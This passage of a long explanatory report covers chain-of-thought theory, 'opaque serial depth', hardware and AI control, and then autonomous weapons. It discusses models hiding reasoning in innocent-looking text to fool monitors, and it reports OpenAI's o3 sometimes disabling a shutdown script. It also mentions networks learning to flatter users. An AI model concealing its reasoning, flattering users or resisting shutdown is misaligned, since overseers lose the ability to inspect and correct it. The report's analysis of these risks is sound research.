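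Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved how much this adds. A transformer that writes T steps can reproduce any circuit with T simple gates, by writing down the output of one gate at a time. The staircase light needs four such gates. If only one switch is up, the model writes the following:

1. Is at least one switch up? 1
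2. Are both up? 0
3. What is the opposite of line 2? 1
4. Are lines 1 and 3 both 1? 1, so the light is on.

At each step, attention retrieves the gate's two input values, and the rest of the layer applies the gate. The number of layers stays the same however deep the circuit is.

The length of the chain matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the chain adds very little to what a transformer can compute. If it grows in proportion to the length itself, that is enough for the room swaps. If it can grow as some power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, the usual definition of a reasonable time. These proofs use an idealised form of attention and show only that suitable weights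 exist, which training may not find.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. The networks solved the task when they wrote out intermediate steps, but without those steps their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers. In a third version, the networks were trained to predict the intermediate results as extra answers but could not read them back as input. This did not work well, so the advantage came from using the steps and not just from training on extra answers.

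*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested ten current models on lists of room swaps. On the five lists of 1,000 swaps, three models solved all five, two solved four, one solved one and four solved none. One list ended with everyone in their original room, so a model could get it right by answering that nobody had moved. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which solved all five, wrote a median of about 3,100 tokens of reasoning for 100 swaps, 9,000 for 300 and 27,700 for 1,000. That is close to 30 tokens per swap at every length, as expected if the model works through the list in order.

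Long chains are fragile because a single mistake spoils everything after it. A model that gets each swap right 99.9% of the time finishes a list of 1,000 swaps without a mistake only 37% of the time. A model can also run out of tokens before it answers, as Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra did on every 1,000-swap list with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

Lee then had the language model only extract the swaps from the text, while a small conventional program applied them in order. Eight of the ten models that Lee tested this way on 1,000 swaps solved every list. The other two, with only 4 billion weights each, solved three of the five. Sonnet's median time fell from 136 seconds to 10, partly because it could read several pieces of the list at once. The test is small, with five lists of each length, and Lee works for a company. The task was also unusually easy to divide, since a simple text-matching rule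 could extract the swaps without a language model. But the test shows a sensible way to use both kinds of machine, with a parallel network for reading and a serial program for the part that depends on order.

The theorems do not explain every failure. When Lee asked a model with 27 billion weights to combine two rearrangements, it got 3 of 100 answers right without visible reasoning and 96 of 100 when it could write out its steps. Combining two rearrangements takes one round, and the model has far more than one layer, so it had probably never learned to do this without writing out the steps. Lee notes that a limit for arbitrarily long lists does not establish the cause of errors on short ones.

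### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argued more broadly that progress in reasoning, decision-making and predicting how things move requires more computing steps in a row, and that more parallel computation will not be enough. They compared many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that may take the same total work. People can fill in the easy squares separately, but each square in the hard puzzle depends on others.

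They call a problem inherently serial if the number of steps must grow faster than any power of the logarithm of its size, even with very many processors. They give the example of predicting the positions of colliding particles, because billiard balls can in principle carry out any computation. By this definition the room swaps are a parallel problem, since a million of them take only twenty rounds. Li and colleagues call the same task inherently serial because they apply the term to any problem that a fixed number of layers can't solve. Performance on room swaps therefore tests the transformer's limit, but not the strict form of the hypothesis.

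Liu and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. A problem can be serial in the worst case even though most cases people meet can be solved in parallel. An approximate answer may also need far fewer steps than an exact one. Weather forecasters, for example, do not need to know the position of every molecule.

The closest thing to a test is *Ceiling of a Task* by He, Fan and colleagues (2026). They trained small transformers on tasks like the room swaps. Networks that wrote out their steps solved lists of every length up to 128 items, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps before the final answer. Networks without written steps did well on short lists but failed on longer ones. Adding layers let them handle somewhat longer lists, which is strong evidence that depth was the limit.

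He and colleagues also erased the written reasoning of larger models on competition mathematics, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that mathematics needs serial work, because erasing the finished reasoning often erases the answer too. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, presumably because the answer was still there. Nobody knows how well a network could do on these problems in a single pass after ideal training.

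Comparing one long attempt with many short ones also tests the hypothesis. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, that chance is only about 0.01%. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes how the gains from repeated attempts level off and concludes that models have to put more computation into each attempt. On image tasks in *UniT* (2026), four pictures refined in sequence were about as good as the best of ten made separately. These counts leave out the computation used to check and choose pictures.

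*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning brings little further gain on questions that depend on knowing facts. A model that never learned someone's date of birth can't work it out by reasoning for longer.

The hypothesis is therefore well supported for some tasks, but the share of intellectual work that needs long chains of steps is unknown. If that share is large, it counts against copying the brain's hardware, because neurons are very slow at performing steps one after another. Liu and colleagues call for processors that run each step faster and move less data, such as Cerebras's wafer-sized chip. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) also reports that GPUs run strongly serial networks badly.

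### Architecture and control

How well people can control a system may also depend on whether it works in parallel or in series, and whether it uses rules or learned weights. Control here means being able to predict what the system will do, inspect how it reaches a result, correct it and stop it.

| | Predict | Inspect | Correct | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | by proof if the program is small, otherwise by testing | every rule is readable | change a rule, then check it against the others | switch off |
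| Trained network on digital chips | by testing | every weight is readable, but few have a known meaning | retrain, then copy the new weights | switch off every copy |
| Network that reasons in text | by testing | also the written steps, if they are legible and honest | retrain, or reject a bad step | also interrupt it between steps |
| Analog or self-assembled device | by testing each device | only the signals that engineers can measure | adjust each device separately | switch off |

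#### Explicit rules

People can verify a program like the small one in Lee's experiment. Five people can occupy five rooms in 120 ways, so the program uses a table of 14,400 entries (120 × 120) to combine any two rearrangements. Another program can check every entry. If the table and the instructions for using it are correct, and the program receives the right swaps, its final answer is correct for a list of any length.

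Nobody can give the same guarantee for the network that reads the text. In one test, Lee used a small network to read 299 streams of 43,687 events each, and it read 298 of them perfectly. In the remaining stream it misread event 278, and the state was wrong from then on, even though the program that combined the events made no mistake.

The behaviour of a large set of rules is also hard to predict, even when each rule is clear. Suppose someone adds a safety rule to the car-diagnosis program: if there is a smell of petrol, do not connect jump leads. The program now gives contradictory instructions for a car that has a flat battery and smells of petrol. If there are only four rules, whoever wrote them will probably notice the conflict, but 1,000 rules make 499,500 pairs to compare and about 166 million groups of three.

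The trading firm Knight Capital had this kind of surprise in 2012, when it installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new software switched on an old, unused function, which sent out millions of unwanted orders over about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Every instruction in the program was readable, but nobody predicted what the combination would do.

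#### Trained networks on digital chips

An engineer can read every weight in a digital network. But a single weight, such as the 0.883 in the earlier backpropagation example, means little without the others, and a large language model has hundreds of billions. So people learn how the model will behave mainly by testing it, and a test covers only the situations someone thought to include.

Digital hardware helps with this because engineers can save the network, run it again on the same input, change a few weights to see the effect, and restore the saved version. They can also test a thousand copies at once and send a correction to all of them. Results may differ slightly between machines. Lee found that a network's internal scores differed between two machines running identical inputs, by enough that a close decision could in principle change.

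Retraining a network to fix one mistake can cause another, because the same weights contribute to many answers. Networks are also easy to copy, and a network is harder to stop if somebody else has a copy.

#### Reasoning in text

People can read and inspect a model's written chain of thought. Because a transformer has few layers, a task may need more steps in a row than one pass allows, and some of the work must then go through the text. A model tracking a thousand room swaps has to write down where people are from time to time, and a second program can check those lines. A model working out a long and complicated deception might also have to write down some of its reasoning, which could be checked in the same way.

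In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument quantitative by defining opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations a model can do without passing through something people can interpret, such as a written word. They count operations with at most two inputs, so adding four numbers counts as two steps, first adding two pairs in parallel and then adding the two sums.

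A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply and one to apply each unit's rule. The second takes four, because it must also add four numbers, which takes two steps. The output unit takes three steps to multiply and add. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on depth of 4,490 for the smallest they examined and 11,662 for the largest.

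Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each word, and S is the length of the text in words. With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per word and 131,072 words, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling d raises the depth only to 5,400, while doubling L instead raises it to 10,320.

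A different architecture could raise the opaque depth much further. Some experimental models feed their internal numbers back into the network instead of writing a word, a method called latent reasoning. If the model in this example did that 1,000 times before it wrote anything, its opaque depth would be about 5 million, compared with 5,160 if it wrote 1,000 words instead. With a permanent memory made of unreadable numbers, opaque depth would have no fixed limit, because each piece of reasoning could build on what earlier ones had stored.

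Sheffield and colleagues, working at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found no open text-reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and found that depth has grown only slowly in recent years. They want AI companies to publish the depth of their models. A company can calculate depth before training begins, but can test how informative a model's reasoning is only once the model exists.

The argument has an important gap, because low opaque depth exposes only long reasoning. Feldman and Ballard estimated that a brain recognises a picture in 100 steps, and sixty layers are not far below that, so a network may do a good deal in one pass. Deciding to give a false answer could take far fewer steps.

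A model could also write its steps in a form that people misunderstand. He and colleagues note that their theorems require the chain to carry information but not to be honest or readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a transformer could in theory hide reasoning in innocent-looking text, and expect that deliberate training could teach it to. But they report that models have so far struggled to deceive a monitor on tasks that require a chain of thought. The argument is a good reason to keep reasoning in words, but people still have to check whether they can trust the words.

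*Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported a decrease in monitorability, which is how well people can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but could include greater depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said only that the depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

#### Analog and self-assembled devices

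Rager and Webster, in a post on the discussion site LessWrong, examine hardware made from a random network of tiny wires. Engineers put a drop of liquid containing the wires onto a surface, where they settle into a different pattern in each device. Signals can strengthen or weaken the junctions between wires, so the network briefly retains a trace of earlier signals.

Such a network can do simple image recognition without anyone designing its connections. Engineers send in a signal, measure the voltages at a few contacts and train a small conventional program to turn those voltages into an answer. They don't need to know what happens between the contacts, but the network is hard to inspect because no file records its wiring or the state of each junction.

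These networks are also hard to correct. Rager and Webster say that researchers can't yet control how the networks rewire themselves, and that they know of no work on interpreting AI at the level of such hardware. They suggest that the digital computer used to train a device could also serve as a model for studying it. They also worry that self-assembly might one day make AI hardware cheap enough to build outside a chip factory, which would make it harder for governments to monitor. Current networks have mostly short-term memory and do only basic tasks, so these dangers are still speculative.

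A system is easier to control in one respect if its learned knowledge works only in a single device, as in Hinton's mortal computation. It can't spread by copying itself to other machines, so switching off the device stops it. But people also can't test a thousand copies, restore an earlier version or send out a correction.

### Is a brain-like design safer?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that attempts to copy a whole human brain would first produce what he called neuromorphic AI, because researchers might learn enough about the brain to borrow some of its methods before they could copy a particular person faithfully. A faithful copy would at least have human motives, and a system designed from clear principles might be possible to analyze. An AI built from a mixture of half-understood brain mechanisms might be powerful but have neither advantage.

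Bostrom worries mainly about people borrowing algorithms from the brain without understanding them, and such algorithms could run on ordinary chips. The same worry applies to today's language models, which people also understand poorly, even though they were not copied from a brain. Whether his neuromorphic AI would be worse than these models depends on what its builders copied. For example, copying the way a brain keeps information circulating would let a system reason for longer without writing anything down.

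*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap by a group of neuroscientists and AI researchers, argues the opposite. Humans, the only known agents with general intelligence, usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. The group thinks AI could become safer by imitating the brain's representations and architecture, or by training on recordings of brain activity. It also suggests using neuroscience methods to study artificial networks.

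People are an imperfect model for safety, though, since they also lie and fight wars. Much of their good behaviour depends on laws and on no individual being much more powerful than everyone else. A machine that copied the human brain's abilities would not automatically face the same limits. The more specific proposals are easier to defend, because researchers can test whether training on brain recordings makes a network more reliable. They can do this on GPUs, so the case for learning from the brain does not depend on brain-like chips.

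### Hardware, learning, goals and permissions

The simulation argument implies that a network can give the same answers, including dangerous ones, on a GPU as on a digital neuromorphic chip. Hardware can still affect control through speed, cost, ease of copying and how much of the system's state people can read. For example, a faster chip leaves people less time to interrupt a mistake.

Other differences that people attribute to hardware come from learning. Suppose a company tests a robot in 10,000 situations and then lets it learn from experience for a month. Learning changes the robot's network, so the test results no longer describe it, whether the robot learns on a Loihi chip or updates its weights on a GPU every night. Engineers can keep either network fixed after testing, but this makes it less adaptable.

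The training goal that engineers choose affects how a network behaves, whatever chip it runs on. A network of a given size may learn to flatter users if it is rewarded for answers they like, or to contradict them if it is rewarded for correct answers. Examining the processor's design would not show which behavior the network had learned.

Permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. The doorbell camera at the beginning of the report can only ring a bell, so if it mistakes a shadow for a visitor, someone walks to the door for nothing. If the owner connects the camera to the lock, the same mistake unlocks the house, and if an army connects it to a weapon, the mistake can kill someone. A separate limit, such as a lock that opens only with a key, works whether the program uses rules, a GPU or a tangle of wires, as long as the program cannot change the limit.

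## 2008–2026: machines compared with human soldiers

Lin, Bekey and Abney wrote in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a study for the US Navy, that robots could search caves, clear roadside bombs and patrol streets under sniper fire without getting tired. Robots would also not feel the stress and anger that lead some soldiers to commit war crimes. They adopted the roboticist Ronald Arkin's standard that a robot should obey the law on the battlefield better than people do, but need not be ethically perfect. Arkin later told army researchers that his main concern was civilian casualties, according to the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot* (2014).

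The United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, where they had disposed of 10,000 bombs by 2007, but most were semi-autonomous at best. Congress wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, but the army fell far short of that target.

### The argument for brain-like weapons

Some writers thought brain-like hardware could close this gap. Bekey, Lin and Abney (2011), in *Ethical implications of intelligent robots*, suggested that neuromorphic research "may hold the key" to robots that people would trust with ordinary attack decisions. A 2013 opinion piece in USNI News called DARPA's SyNAPSE programme the next step towards autonomous machines. Nayef Al-Rodhan, a philosopher and neuroscientist in Geneva, contrasted brain-like chips with conventional computers, which he called "linear". In *The Moral Code* (2015), he predicted that robots with brain-like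 chips would have humanlike intelligence, and in *Neuromorphic Computers* (2016), he imagined armies sending such robots into combat zones to decide their own course of action.

The fullest version comes from a law student at Brigham Young University. Sharp (2021), in *Status of the Operator*, argued that neuromorphic weapons could follow the laws of war more faithfully than either soldiers or earlier machines. Put together, these writings contain roughly the following argument:

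1. The laws of war require judgements that depend on the situation, and no fixed list of instructions covers every situation.
2. Conventional computers are too rigid to make such judgements.
3. Brain-like chips can learn and adapt, so they would give a weapon humanlike judgement.
4. They would also show how they reached a decision, so that commanders could trust the weapon and answer for it.
5. The weapon would still be free of fatigue, panic, revenge and fear for itself.
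6. It could therefore follow the laws of war at least as well as a human soldier.

Sharp defends the whole argument. Al-Rodhan shares her contrast between the two kinds of computer, but expects a humanlike machine to have humanlike faults.

### What the law requires

A soldier must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm. The principles of necessity and humanity rule out destruction and suffering that serve no legitimate military purpose.

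Suppose a sniper is firing at a patrol from the roof of a block of flats. A program might estimate from video that 12 people are inside. Whether their deaths would be excessive depends on what stopping the sniper would achieve. That would be little if the patrol can take another street, but a great deal if the sniper is holding up the evacuation of a hospital. So the program needs information about the commander's plan as well as the video. There is also no agreement on how many deaths a given military advantage justifies, so there are no undisputed right answers to train the program on.

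The law holds people to a standard of reasonableness, however, and Sharp argues that it prescribes an analysis but doesn't require a human brain to do it. People often do this analysis badly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, because they believed it was descending to attack. The ship's computers had correctly shown that it was climbing. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection from machines, but it doesn't show whether a computer could weigh the sniper against the residents, which is much harder for a computer than reading an altitude.

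### Rigid rules and rigid hardware

Sharp quotes a US Department of Energy report that calls the architecture of conventional computers rigid and says that a neuromorphic device changes with its history. That is true of the circuits, but a neural network on a GPU also changes with its history, because training alters its weights. The car-diagnosis program described earlier was rigid because a programmer had written its rules, and would have been just as rigid on a brain-like chip.

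Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, said in The Engineer's *Developing autonomous fighting machines* that "you can't put the Geneva Convention into a computer" because its ambiguities and apparent contradictions need human reasoning. This objection to hand-written rules resembles Hubert Dreyfus's argument that every rule has exceptions. The same answer applies to both, since a network can learn from examples on conventional hardware.

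Al-Rodhan's evidence against conventional computers was already out of date. He cited the 16,000 processors that Google's 2012 network used, three years after Coates and colleagues had done the same job with 12 GPUs.

A 2017 study for the Pentagon, which Sharp also quotes, gives a better explanation of why machines fail in war. Training data may not resemble the real world, and some mistakes are much worse than others. If a district has 10,000 people, 100 of them fighters, a program that classifies 99% of each group correctly will mark 99 fighters as targets, along with 99 of the 9,900 civilians. Half of its targets would be civilians, and running the program on a different chip would not change that.

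### Learning on the chip

Sharp's main technical evidence for brain-like judgement is an experiment by Nabil Imam and Thomas Cleland (2020), who ran a spiking network modelled on the brain's smell circuits on Intel's Loihi chip. The network learned ten odours from one sample of each and did not forget earlier ones as it learned new ones. Ordinary networks often forget in this situation, so this seemed a useful advantage.

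Dennler and colleagues repeated part of the study in 2024 and cast doubt on the result. They found that the network had trouble recognising the same gas when it was presented again. A simple lookup table did the original task at least as well. Even if the network had worked as first reported, telling ten smells apart is a much simpler task than recognising that a man is about to surrender. Sharp herself writes that practical use of the technology is at an early stage and that spiking networks are less accurate in some settings.

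Learning during a mission would also create a legal problem. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine, before they adopt a weapon, whether its use would be unlawful. If a weapon kept learning, its behaviour would change in ways that neither this review nor its safety tests had covered. An enemy could also exploit the learning, for example by sending unarmed people past a robot sentry every day until it stopped treating movement there as a threat. Fixing the weights before each mission would prevent this, but it would also remove the adaptability that Sharp values most.

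### Transparency

According to Sharp, conventional networks don't provide explanations because they have "deterministic outputs". She thinks neuromorphic systems would be more transparent because they can express their outputs as probabilities. Reviewers could then see the weapon's uncertainty, and she infers that they could also see its reasons.

This inference does not work, because if a program reports an 83% chance that a man is armed, the commander knows how confident it is but not why. It may have learned that men who carry long objects are usually armed, and give the same 83% for a farmer with a spade. A commander can still forbid the weapon to fire below 99%, but this is useful only if the program's probabilities are accurate where the weapon is used.

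Working with probabilities does not require a brain-like chip either. Sharp quotes Intel as saying that probabilistic methods can augment existing deep-learning systems. Conventional image classifiers already score each category, though the scores are often overconfident.

In a footnote, Sharp quotes a developer who says that users of her company's network can see which nodes are active. Engineers can see this in any digital network without knowing what the activity means, and in spiking networks the timing of the spikes makes the activity harder to interpret. The hardware therefore provides almost no support for Sharp's transparency claim.

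### Would a brain-like robot want to survive?

Al-Rodhan believes that people are born neither moral nor immoral and that a powerful survival instinct guides their actions. In *The Moral Code*, he warned that neuromorphic chips might give robots human weaknesses such as hesitation and selfishness. He thought a robot that could rewrite its own code might start out amoral and eventually compete with humans for survival. In *A Neurophilosophy of Autonomous Weapons and Warfare* (2020), he added that robots that acquired humanlike morality might be less willing to sacrifice themselves.

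If he is right, a brain-like weapon would lose one advantage that Sharp counts on. She points out that a robot with no concern for itself could hold its fire until someone shot at it, which a frightened soldier might not do.

But spikes and local memory do not produce a wish to survive. Animals have that wish because those that avoided death left more offspring. A chip that copies neurons has not gone through that selection, and TrueNorth showed no sign of such a wish when engineers switched it off.

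A robot could still learn to protect itself if doing so served its goal. Suppose a drone earns one point for each day of surveillance and is likely to last ten more days. It scores more by staying away from a target if a suicide attack is worth five points, but more by attacking if the attack is worth 20. Designers can change the drone's apparent attachment to life by changing that one number, and the calculation is the same on a GPU. In 2025 Palisade Research, a safety organisation, found that OpenAI's o3, a model that runs on conventional chips, sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. Al-Rodhan's worry therefore deserves attention, but he is wrong to link it to the hardware rather than the machine's goal.

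The argument's remaining claim is that a machine could one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Whether it does depends on how it is trained and tested and what tasks its commander gives it. Trials with conventional hardware show how much of a soldier's work machines can already do.

### Dogfights

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot who wore a virtual-reality headset, and won all five rounds.

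Heron had trained its neural network in about four billion simulated fights by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that score well. The contest suited the program in two other ways. It was always given its opponent's exact position, while the pilot had to look for the program's aircraft. It also made head-on gun attacks, which air forces forbid in training because the aircraft might collide, although a real enemy might be just as aggressive.

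The next step was a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA and the US Air Force made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of software. The program ran on digital computers in the aircraft. In September 2023 it flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but never had to take over during these fights. DARPA did not publish a score, so the flights are evidence that the program could fly safely at close quarters, but not that it fought better than a person.

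### Drone races

Drone races give a fairer comparison, because the result is public and both sides fly the same kind of aircraft. Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*, tested a drone called Swift against three human champions. The pilots had a week to practise on the indoor course, which had seven gates. Swift worked as follows:

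1. It estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors.
2. A neural network found the gates in the picture, and the program corrected the position by comparing them with a map of the course.
3. A second, very small network, with two layers of 128 units, turned the drone's position and speed into commands for thrust and rotation.

The control network took less than an hour to train in a simulator on one desktop computer. The whole system then ran on the drone's Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer with a GPU.

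Swift won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest race time by about half a second. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for the human pilots. At 20 metres a second, a drone travels 0.8 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 metres in 220. But Swift knew the course in advance and needed lighting similar to that in its training data. It also could not recover from a crash and continue, as a human pilot sometimes can.

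In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions of the Drone Racing League in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi, using only one forward-facing camera and another Nvidia Jetson. In a rematch there in January 2026, a human champion narrowly beat the best autonomous drone. The best autonomous drones and human champions are therefore close to equal at this task, and the drones use no brain-like hardware.

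### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Most attack drones in Ukraine still have a pilot, who sees through the drone's camera by radio. Jamming often breaks the link, and so do hills and buildings when the drone flies low. Engineers on both sides have therefore added a limited form of autonomy:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards a target and marks it on the screen.
2. A program finds the same patch of the picture in each new frame.
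3. If the patch drifts to the right, the program steers right, and so on until the drone hits.

In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that autonomous guidance raised drones' hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones needed for each hit falls from nearly seven to fewer than one and a half. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but the benefit is large enough that both armies have adopted the method. The guidance runs on small, cheap digital boards.

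The makers of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that can recognise 64 kinds of military object, told *New Scientist* in 2023 that it had attacked without a human operator on a small scale. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (November 2026) described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported activists' claims that armed drones had struck independently in a few cases, but not on a wide scale. The two accounts are compatible if independent strikes are rare. Outsiders would find either account hard to check, because a drone's wreckage seldom shows whether a person chose the target.

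Ground robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and fire machine guns. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. About a year later, another unit said a robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days, with a break for reloading and maintenance every two days. These machines kept soldiers out of danger, but people still did the thinking and controlled them from a distance.

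| Trial | Result | Computer on board | Part of a soldier's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | program won 5–0 | none, as the aircraft were simulated | manoeuvring and shooting, with perfect information |
| X-62A, 2022–2023 | no score published | digital computers | flying in close combat, without firing |
| Swift, 2023 | won 15 of 25 races | small GPU computer | fast flying on a known course |
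| Abu Dhabi race, 2025 | beat three former champions | small GPU computer | the same, with one camera |
| Drone guidance in Ukraine | hit rate up from 10–20% to 70–80% | small digital boards | hitting a target that a person chose |
| Armed ground robot in Ukraine | held a position for 45 days | remote control | staying in a dangerous place and firing on command |

None of these machines is known to have used a neuromorphic chip.

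### What soldiers still do better

Rough ground remains difficult for machines. In RACER, another DARPA programme, driverless vehicles covered about 240 kilometres of open country in Texas in 2023 at up to 48 kilometres an hour. They did far better than the Autonomous Land Vehicle of the 1980s, but a soldier also has to climb through a window, search a cellar and drag a friend out of a ditch. Soldiers can stay in a trench for weeks on food and water, while the machine-gun robot needed people to service it every two days.

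Recognizing surrender is even harder for a machine. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade sent robots against a Russian dugout. According to the brigade, the soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and a drone guided them to Ukrainian lines. The robots' human operators could read the sign. A guidance program that tracks a patch of pixels would have continued its attack, and if the radio link had already failed, nobody could have called it off.

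Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), doubts that machines can use context to understand such signals the way people do. Today's best image models could probably read the cardboard sign. It is much less certain that they could tell a wounded man reaching for a bandage from one reaching for a grenade, through smoke and in half a second. Soldiers get this wrong too, and no published trial compares them with machines.

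### Power, weight and jammed radios

Brain-like chips use little energy, which may matter most on the battlefield, depending on what else the machine has to power. The figures below are illustrative.

A small drone might use 200 watts to fly and 15 watts to run a GPU computer. With a 72-watt-hour battery, it would fly for 20 minutes. Replacing the GPU with a 1-watt chip would add less than a minute and a half of flight time.

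The 1-watt chip is a real advantage, though, for a machine that has to watch and wait, such as a stationary sentry robot. If the robot's camera and radio use 5 watts and its GPU 15, a 1,000-watt-hour battery lasts 50 hours. Replacing the GPU with the 1-watt chip cuts the total to 6 watts, and the battery lasts 167 hours, or about a week. A conventional design can also save power by adding a quarter-watt motion detector that switches the GPU on only when something moves. If that happens 5% of the time, the average is also 6 watts and the battery lasts just as long.

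Battery weight matters most to people travelling on foot. Running the 15-watt computer for a day takes 360 watt-hours, which requires nearly two kilograms of batteries, while the 1-watt chip needs about 120 grams of batteries for the same period.

Jamming makes the problem harder because a drone that has lost its radio link can't send its work to a data centre, as a chatbot on a phone can, and has only the chips it carries. A language model with 100 billion weights needs two H100 chips, which would use up about 170 kilograms of batteries a day. A truck with a generator could supply that power, but a small robot could not.

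The in-practice version of the hardware claim is therefore most plausible here. If good judgement in war needs a very large model, and the model has to run on a small machine, that machine will need a much more efficient kind of chip. No present neuromorphic chip can run such a model either. Meanwhile, both armies also use a simpler remedy. Many of their drones trail an optical fibre several kilometres long, so a person can control them despite radio jamming.

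### Machines in command

*Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) argues that machines may replace officers before infantry. Military planners often speak of "centaurs", teams in which a human directs robots. Sparrow and Henschke expect more "minotaurs", teams in which a machine directs humans.

The argument starts from Moravec's paradox. Software can already combine reports from drones, satellites and cameras, find targets and rank them. Robots are still bad at crossing mud and snow, climbing stairs and loading ammunition. Similarly, in Amazon's warehouses, a program decides what to fetch and from where, and people fetch it.

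Sparrow and Henschke also expect machines' advice to soldiers to gradually become orders. Studies find that people tend to trust automated systems that are usually right. If a soldier's headset marks a doorway as dangerous, using more information than the soldier has, ignoring the warning could get the squad killed. The two suspect that this shift has already happened with the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles, and its land-based version. A person may have to approve each shot, but has only moments to do so and little reason to disagree with the system.

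The war in Ukraine only partly supports Sparrow and Henschke. Software there helps to allocate targets, as they predicted, but the ground robots are centaurs, in which a person directs the machine from several kilometres away. Remote control avoids the need to build a robot that can think for itself on rough ground, as long as the link works. Sparrow and Henschke also admit that an artificial general is not yet feasible, because simulations do not represent terrain, weapons and people accurately enough for it to learn from them.

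Putting a machine in command raises its own moral problem. Immanuel Kant held that people must never be treated merely as means, and it is hard to see how a program could respect the soldiers it sends to their deaths. Sparrow and Henschke reply that human generals also sacrifice soldiers for larger purposes, and that armies may have a duty to use whatever command system keeps the most troops alive. They remain uneasy, and add that if it is wrong for a machine to give people orders, it can hardly be acceptable for a machine to kill them.

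### Who is responsible?

One objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody could fairly be blamed for a machine's crimes, and better chips would not answer it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

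Sparrow considers whether to blame the programmers, the commander or the machine. The programmers could not have known what the machine would do, because it learns from experience and acts on its own reasons. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine is hard to make sense of. He argues that respect for an enemy requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

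One reply is that the law can decide in advance who is responsible. Sharp quotes the US delegation to the UN talks, which said that the commander is accountable in all cases. Sparrow himself now suspects that courts will hold someone further up the chain of command responsible. This would give the victims' families somebody to blame, but it does not show that the blame is fair. A better defence of blaming commanders is that they have already done something wrong if they use a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. We similarly blame people who let a dangerous animal loose in a crowd, even though they did not choose whom it bit.

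Sparrow's case also involves a machine with something like beliefs and values. Today's weapons are much simpler. If a weapon guided by software hits the wrong truck, investigators can treat it as they would a faulty missile and ask who built, tested and fired it.

The objection is more serious for Sharp, however, because the more her weapon judges like a person, the closer it comes to the machine Sparrow describes, and the less fair it seems to blame the commander. She relies on transparency to keep commanders in charge of the weapon's decisions, but brain-like chips do not make those decisions transparent.

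### Dignity

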